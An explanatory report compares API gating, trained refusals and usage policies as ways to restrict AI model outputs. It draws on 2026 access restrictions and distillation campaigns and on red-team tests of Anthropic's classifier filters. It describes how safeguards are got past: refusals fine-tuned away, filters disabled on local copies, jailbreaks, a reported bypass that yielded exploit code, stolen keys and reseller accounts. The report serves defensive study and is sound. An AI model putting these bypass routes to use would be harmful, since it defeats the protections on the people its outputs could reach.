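# API gating, RLHF-based refusals and usage policies: how each restricts what an AI model produces

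## Three ways to restrict outputs, and the forms in which models are released

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. A model that can draft a business letter can often also write software for breaking into other people's computers, so the companies that develop these models try to restrict what users get out of them. They do this in three main ways. API gating means keeping the model on a server and setting conditions on who may send it requests and what the requests and responses may contain. For RLHF-based refusals, developers train the model to decline some requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate higher. Usage policies are a provider's written rules on permitted uses, which bind the user through a contract or a licence.

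How well each of these methods works depends on how the developer has released the model. A company can cut off a customer's access at any time if the model runs only on the company's own machines, but not once the customer has downloaded a working copy.

### Weights, hosted models, APIs and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine its output for any given input, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, even though training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

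Running a model from downloaded weights takes money and some technical skill, but nobody's permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised Nvidia chips at about $25,000 each, even in compressed form. But people can rent such chips by the hour, and a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 runs on a personal computer.

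Users can reach a hosted model only through a provider's server, and the model's weights stay on that server. Users may type into an app or web page, or write programs that send requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). Either way, every request passes through the provider's machines, and most of what a provider can do about misuse depends on this.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, with or without licence terms. Cloud companies also run these models on their own servers for paying customers. They can monitor and filter their own service, but a customer who dislikes the conditions can download the same weights and run the model elsewhere.

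Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, usually for ordinary purposes such as improving its legal drafting or its command of a language that the original training neglected. It can also remove behaviour that the developer trained in, including refusals. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with access to the weights can do this cheaply.

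### From internal use to unrestricted download

How fully to release a language model became a public question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then published four sizes of the model, from smallest to largest, over nine months. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, the company kept the weights private and opened an API to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) said it did this partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, because it could keep adjusting access to an API after finding harmful uses, which it could not do with a published model.

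*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges such choices on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. On this scale, more open systems are easier for outsiders to study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate decision that can apply to a hosted model or a download. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels, which supplies most of the current examples in the table below. The table gives approved customers their own row because vetting customers is one of the main things a provider can do. It omits staged release, which is a move from one form to another over time.

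| Form of release | Examples | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Flamingo (Google) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Approved customers | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Public API | Claude 4, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
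| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The developer, including any version a customer has tuned | The developer, which also receives the customer's training examples | The developer |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Llama 4 (Meta), BLOOM (BigScience) | Everyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody in practice; the licensor can end the legal permission |
| Weights without use restrictions | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Everyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

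When a cloud company serves a closed model on the developer's behalf, "the developer" in the table means the two together. A few products, such as the image generator Midjourney, offer an app but no API. For the table's three questions, they belong with the public API because the same company holds the weights and handles the requests.

The same model can be offered under more than one form of release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) describes Mythos as lacking those safeguards. An organisation has to apply and pass verification to use Mythos.

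A developer can withdraw a hosted model from all users at once, sometimes because of a government order. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 returned only for a limited group of approved US organisations.

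An order of that kind could not have recalled downloaded weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary of the scale at the point where weights become public. Until then, a developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. Websites that distribute models can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

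Limiting downloads to vetted people has a poor record. Bernardi and colleagues recount that Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and the weights were on the open internet a week later. The image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to go through a hosted stage first, but its weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads but says it still makes sharing somewhat harder.

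The last two rows of the table differ more in law than in technique. BLOOM's licence sets conditions on how people may use the model. Llama's licence is also restrictive, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues avoid calling Llama "open source". A licence changes what the holder of the weights is allowed to do, but not what they are able to do.

### Where each mechanism acts

API gating restricts access to the model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) distinguishes restrictions on users, such as identity checks and lists of barred persons, from restrictions on usage, which make a system hard to use for a particular purpose, whoever the user is. Filters enforce many of the restrictions on usage. A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), that reads requests or answers and can block them, including answers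 the main model would otherwise give. Filters belong with gating because they have to run where users cannot reach them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people running early versions of Stable Diffusion on their own machines could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort.

RLHF restricts outputs by changing the model's own behaviour. Here, a refusal means a model's trained behaviour of declining all or part of a request. To a user, a refusal can look much like a blocked request, but it comes from the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. Fine-tuning or a jailbreak can defeat it. Fine-tuning changes the model and requires either the weights or an API that allows tuning. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives an answer it was trained or configured to withhold. The definition includes "configured" because people also aim jailbreaks at filters. A jailbreak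 does not change the weights, and anyone who can send the model a request can attempt one.

Usage policies act on the user's incentives. A policy's text doesn't block any output, but it works when users expect that breaking it could lose them an account or a business relationship, or get them sued. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act too difficult to be worth trying, and deterrence by punishment, which penalizes it afterwards. Gating and refusals deter by denial, if they deter at all, and a policy deters by punishment.

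Usage policies and gating overlap, though. A provider's easiest penalty is to close the account, which it can do only because it controls access. Bernardi and colleagues list enforcing terms of service alongside API-only release as ways to limit who gets a capability. That classification seems right for a customer who loses an account, but the policy affects other customers through incentives, since they comply to keep their accounts.

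### Preventing, detecting, deterring and undoing

A safeguard can prevent misuse by keeping the user from getting the output, or detect it by revealing that someone has tried or succeeded. It can also deter misuse by giving people reasons not to try, or undo it by reversing or limiting the consequences afterwards. Asking only whether a safeguard "works" can therefore produce a muddled answer.

The three mechanisms differ in how well they prevent, detect and deter misuse. A trained refusal can prevent it, but does not by itself alert anyone to the request. The provider of a hosted model may have records showing forty attempts in an evening, but if the model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else will see any record of them. API gating can both prevent and detect misuse, since the server that blocks a request can also log it. Anthropic, for instance, announced in June 2026 that it would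 keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. A usage policy mainly deters misuse, and it depends on detection to do so, because people have little to fear from a rule if nobody can tell who broke it.

Undoing the harm from an output is the hardest task. A provider can correct a faulty filter for all its users at once and stop an offender from getting a second answer, but it can't take back the answer the offender has already saved. None of the three mechanisms repairs the resulting damage, for example by restoring a computer system from backups.

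Restrictions on a model also tend to block legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because they come early. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which an actor obtains the necessary capabilities, the misuse does harm, and others respond. Restrictions on a model come at the start of this chain, when the provider knows least about what the user will do with the answer. Police and courts mostly step in later, when they have more facts. Their response is better targeted but may come after the damage, so Anderljung and Hazell favour early restrictions mainly where the potential harm is large, later measures would not be enough, and the restrictions can be reasonably targeted.

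### One request from three people

A single example will help compare the mechanisms. Someone asks a language model for working code to attack a known vulnerability in widely used software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and "known" means that its existence is public, although many organisations will not yet have installed the fix.

The person asking may be an authorised security tester. Companies hire these testers for penetration testing, which means simulating an attack on the company's own systems to find weak points before a real attacker does. Testers use working attack code to show the client that the danger is real. The person may also be a criminal with an account on a hosted model who wants to break into systems whose owners have been slow to fix them, or a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on a rented machine.

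The tester and the criminal with the account can send the same request. Anderljung and Hazell use a similar question, about the most effective ways to hack a network, to show that whether an answer is harmless depends on context that the model's creator often lacks. Anthropic made much the same point about its own models when it launched Fable 5, saying that a query that helps a security professional could be dangerous coming from someone else. The two criminals want the same code for the same purpose, but differ in who holds the model's weights.

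## API gating: who may use the model

With API gating, a model's provider sets conditions on who may query the model and on what may be sent to it or returned. A criminal with an account needs the provider to run the model, so the provider can refuse. Gating works only if nobody outside the provider holds the weights, because a criminal who had them could run the model without the provider.

Conditions on persons come first in practice, since a provider can apply them before anyone has typed a request.

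### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the general idea when GPT-3 was still the leading example. Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with the system. This is meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version of it. The first aim depends on the second, because even careful restrictions do little if the user can retrain the model without them.

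A model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can copy and share, but on the right computer they also do useful work. Publishing the weights gives people both the file and the tool, while a hosted service lets them use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Holding back part of a model doesn't achieve what API gating does, because it can't limit users to the harmless uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online had the whole system, and the rest got no text at all.

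Shevlane also separates restrictions built into the software from procedural ones, which govern how people access it. A developer who doesn't want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could turn away customers who want to use the model for diagnosis. The procedural approach lets other customers keep using a model with medical knowledge. It is also much easier with a hosted model, because a developer can issue licence keys for downloaded software but has no direct way to monitor what people then do with it.

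### From registration to withdrawal

When the security tester signs up for a hosted model, they get an account and usually an API key, a secret string that their programs send with every request. The provider may learn little more than the tester's email address and means of payment. But the later controls depend on registration, because the provider needs an account before it can limit, monitor or close it.

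An identity check ties an account to a real person or organisation, for instance through an official document or company records. This makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban and gives investigators somebody to look for, but it doesn't show what the account holder intends to do.

Eligibility rules then determine which identified people may use the model. Some rules restrict access by country. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Other rules restrict access by profession or purpose. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that OpenAI planned to offer to a select group of approved users. This control matters most for the tester, because only facts about the tester's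 job and client distinguish the request from the criminal's.

A provider can also sort people into tiers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, instead of only admitting or refusing them. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests a tier for researchers, whose logins would let them examine a model more deeply than commercial users can.

Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make in a given period. They work against harms that require many requests, such as spam. But writing attack code for one known vulnerability may take only a handful of requests, and a cap low enough to prevent that would make the service useless to everyone.

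Logging lets the provider review past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a flagged exchange can trigger a review of other conversations on the same account, because attack and defence involve similar technical ideas and a single conversation may not be enough to tell them apart. If the review reveals misuse, the provider can suspend the account.

The last control is to withdraw the model. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are irreversible. A developer that can withdraw a model, or limit what it offers, has some protection if it misjudges the model's effects.

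### Three restrictions in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Restricting access would give defenders a head start. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. According to documentation quoted on the blog of WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, access was by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity work, with no way to sign up.

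Anthropic has since loosened this restriction without ending it. On June 2, it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, provided each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By version 5.2, organisations could apply for access.

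The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months, by Anthropic's count. This is good evidence that the approved users did valuable work with the model, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure that.

The US government's June 12 order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a harder case, because the public had been using Fable since June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

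Anthropic shut out everyone else too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet connection or a payment card may suggest which country a user is in, but neither shows the user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have nationality controls.

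The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also argued in its June 12 statement that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

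Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts agreed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) cites Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at an AI security company, as saying that almost no one in his field thought the facts justified the action. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, some of them Chinese, also presented. He thought the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

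Defenders of the government pointed to Anthropic's own warnings. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks granted that there was "some truth" in the warning. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said in Fortune (2026) that a government will eventually take a company at its word if the company describes its product as a munition often enough.

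The warnings about Mythos explain the government's alarm better than they answer Stamos's point, which was about what the bypass had got out of Fable. A better argument for the directive is that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only safeguards keep Fable users from Mythos's abilities, and somebody had just found a way past those safeguards. But Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, and if a Chinese model gives the same answer as Fable, barring foreigners from Fable does not keep that answer from them.

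The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and had promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

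On June 26, the day of the Commerce letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the administration's request, offered it only to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. They could use the model through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that in the approval process, it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, writing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sol began to reach the general public on July 9, 13 days after the announcement, following what Quartz (2026) called the administration's approval of a broad release.

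Whether the government was giving orders here is disputed. An executive order of June 2 had set up a framework for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described developers' participation as voluntary. In mid-July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now decided which companies got the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House still called participation voluntary. That may be formally correct, but OpenAI received its request within two weeks of a binding order that had taken a competitor's best models offline, so it can't have felt entirely free to refuse.

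### When the wrong person gets through

All three restrictions assume that the provider knows who is using the model. A criminal who successfully poses as a security tester defeats both the identity check and the eligibility rule, which relies on the same false facts. Logging and suspension still work because they respond to what the account does. The impostor can then try again under another name, so the value of a suspension depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. After finding thousands of fraudulent accounts, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most.

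Someone who steals an account can get past even a sound identity check. Whoever holds the password or API key inherits the owner's approval, including any special tier, which makes a vetted customer's account particularly attractive to steal. The remaining safeguard is that the provider or the owner may notice a change in behaviour and cancel the key. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists illegally obtained API keys and stolen credit cards among the means intruders used to reach Claude.

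A customer can pass vetting under their real identity and later misuse the model, which no document could have shown in advance. The provider has to detect this misuse in its logs, but it already knows whom to report. Providers do catch people this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Such reports include only the cases the company found, so they can't establish what share it missed.

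Commercial proxy services buy access to a model and resell it to people whom the provider would refuse. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, so country restrictions are the first to fail. Banning one account achieves little because these services replace it with another. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with ordinary customers' requests mixed in. The company can still look for coordination across accounts, such as shared payment methods or identical timing, and exchange its findings with other laboratories and with the cloud companies that also sell its models.

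### Copying a model through its answers

According to Anthropic, the main resale customers were other AI laboratories, which wanted the answers as training material. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model through an API defeats Shevlane's second aim, preventing reproduction, without requiring access to the weights.

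In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running such campaigns, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

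In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Lawfare reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic was describing five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, and Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba.

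These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, based on technical traces and, in some cases, other companies' observations. The totals may overlap, and some of the growth could come from better detection. Above all, the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much they improved the laboratories' models.

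However, the figures do show why rate limits fail. The 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. Plenty of ordinary customers use a model more than that, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have restricted them. Individual requests can also look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

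Detection across accounts is therefore the main control that remains, but a laboratory can avoid it by buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, as some have done, according to ClawBeat. Such a laboratory needs no account of its own, so the provider can suspend only the reseller. Once the new model exists, the provider has no control over it. Anthropic thinks such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if their makers publish the weights, anyone can obtain the models.

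Theft of the weights would be worse for the provider than distillation, which yields an imitation and takes time, computing power and millions of requests that the provider may notice. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself, and registration, tiers, rate limits and logs don't apply to that copy. Shevlane therefore counts strong cybersecurity against theft among the basic controls on reproduction, since all the others depend on the weights staying private.

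### The costs of a gate

Rules that keep out criminals also keep out legitimate users who resemble them on paper or lack the right connections. Under Glasswing's original terms, a competent tester at a small firm could not use Mythos Preview without an invitation, however good the reason. WaveSpeed's post describes a search of about forty minutes for a way to apply, which found none. The June directive excluded people by nationality, which has no obvious connection to how they intended to use the model.

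Researchers can study how a model behaves through an API, but they need more access to study how it works inside. Shevlane cites work on GPT-3's truthfulness and biases that needed only the API. One proposal for studying a model's internals is for researchers to send their analysis code to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the results. When Shevlane wrote, it was an open question how much of a model's workings outsiders could see before they could reconstruct it. Running a controlled service may also be too expensive for small developers, such as university laboratories. Shevlane suggests a shared hub that would host many developers' models and use common standards to decide who gets access.

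Gating also gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Shevlane makes two replies to this criticism. The first is that publishing a model spreads power less than it seems to. Publication lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, just as wider sales of handcuffs would not give ordinary people the power of arrest. The main beneficiaries may be those who already have power. The second reply is that governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could set the standards for access, much as the law forbids shops from selling alcohol to children.

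The first reply seems right about surveillance tools, which are most useful to employers and states. It is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, since a small organisation with access could use it to protect itself. The events of 2026 tested the second reply. A government did take part in decisions about access, but the letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a statutory process with clear rules. It had particular reason to want one. ABC News reports that the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Companies hoping for early access were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme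 as highly sought after in corporate America.

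## API gating: filters on requests and answers

A provider that vets its most important customers still knows little about most users of a public service. Gating for these users depends mainly on filters that check the requests going into the model and the answers coming out.

A filter, unlike a trained refusal, is separate from the model's weights, so the provider can replace it or make it stricter without retraining the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, notes that users of open-weight models can simply disable such filters.

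Some newer filters read the main model's internal calculations as well as its text, which ties them more closely to one model. They still count as gating because they work only while the provider runs them.

### From request to review

Suppose a criminal with an account asks for code to attack a known vulnerability. Before the model answers, an input classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a limit the provider chose, the server returns a short notice and the model produces nothing.

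If the request isn't blocked, the model starts to answer. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chat services show them to the user as they appear. An output classifier therefore has to judge unfinished answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. The server stops sending text once this score passes a limit. The server can't take back what the user has already read, so any delay matters. During one test of the system, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

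OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether each conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Conversations on those topics go to a slower model, which compares the answer with a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the server pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

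The server also logs what happened. An account that triggers enough warnings may get a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a human review. OpenAI can then apply stricter filters to that account, ask the user to apply for its vetted-access programme, or suspend the account.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A filter makes a false positive when it flags something harmless and a false negative when it lets something harmful through. It flags anything that scores above a limit called the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the provider needs a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues decided how many false positives they would accept, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit.

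How likely a flagged request is to be harmful also depends on how common harmful requests are. For example, a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,900 |

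Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flagged requests are harmful, or 0.94%. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to just under 1%. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Automatic blocking can still make sense at these rates. Wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand seems justified if it stops 95 attempts to get help with a weapon, but not if it stops 95 rude jokes. A provider can also make a wrong block less annoying. OpenAI, for example, lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model.

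Having people review every one of the day's flags, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours, a full working day for more than 100 people. Suspending accounts after a single flag would be worse, because it would punish about 105 innocent users for each guilty one.

Reviewers do better if they start with a group in which misuse is more common. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about half of the same filter's flags would be correct. It therefore makes sense to review accounts with repeated flags, but some honest users, such as security testers and chemistry teachers, may trigger the filter every day. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a list of the most-flagged accounts will probably include honest specialists as well as criminals.

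### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Anthropic's researchers trained their filters using a constitution, here a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then made more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known types of jailbreak, and they mixed in harmless material from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples. The permitted half of the list is needed to keep the filters from blocking too much.

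Anthropic tested the filters by paying outsiders to attack them, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

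They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring answers also exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, so they were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

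Requiring success on every question makes sense for weapons of this kind, because building one takes many steps and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with most of them. A filter that sometimes fails can therefore still obstruct the project. This reasoning is much less reassuring when a criminal wants attack code, since one good answer may be enough.

The filters that passed this test were too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a second version from a smaller model, with new thresholds and many more examples of permitted content. They tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The system blocked 95% of these attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage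 points. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The test behind the 14% contained only requests that could plausibly work, because the researchers had removed attempts that failed even against a model without safety training. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the unfiltered model complies with most harmful requests. The more serious limitation is that Sharma and colleagues do not have a single system that achieved both of their main results. The strict version survived thousands of hours of attack by human red-teamers, but only the later version refused few ordinary requests.

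### The 2026 successor

Further tests showed that reading requests and answers separately was a weakness, because an answer can look harmless when read without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange. The new filter roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious flaws, but cost 50% more to run.

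The researchers brought the cost down by adding a cheap check in front of it. Their final version uses a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe scores every exchange at almost no extra cost and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the full classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

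A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most jailbreaks. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's also works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table gives the results for all four versions. A jailbreak counts as a serious flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

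| Filter | Serious flaws found | Red-team attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a full classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

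The fall in cost is the clearest gain. The 3.5% in the last row is relative to the cost of the earlier filters, not the cost of running the model.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the separate filters in their table had already reached 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. In the invented example, refusing 0.05% of traffic would still mean 5,000 blocks a day. Only 100 requests are harmful, so at least 98% of those blocks would be mistakes.

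Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious flaw, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At the old filters' rate, the same number of attempts would have exposed three or four serious flaws. This is encouraging, though luck could explain some of the difference. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small filter in front, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

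### How long experts need

Anthropic designed both the filters and these tests, so outside measurements are useful. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a jailbreak that was already public, and more than 7 hours for the later one, for which they had to develop a new jailbreak. A novice would probably need far longer.

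The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That reading is too generous. Results also differ widely among systems of the same age, so comparing two systems can't show how much of the difference came from six months of progress. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, reported that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across the latest models from different providers, the time varied tenfold, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

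Davies also calls the time needed a rough metric, but it at least shows where companies have put their effort. The institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the gains mainly to companies' work on their defences. Much of that work went into filters against biological misuse, which are also easier to build than filters for some other subjects because fewer legitimate requests resemble the harmful ones.

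The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested for the report. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, in February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers can do much of the work of finding jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure of how safe a system is.

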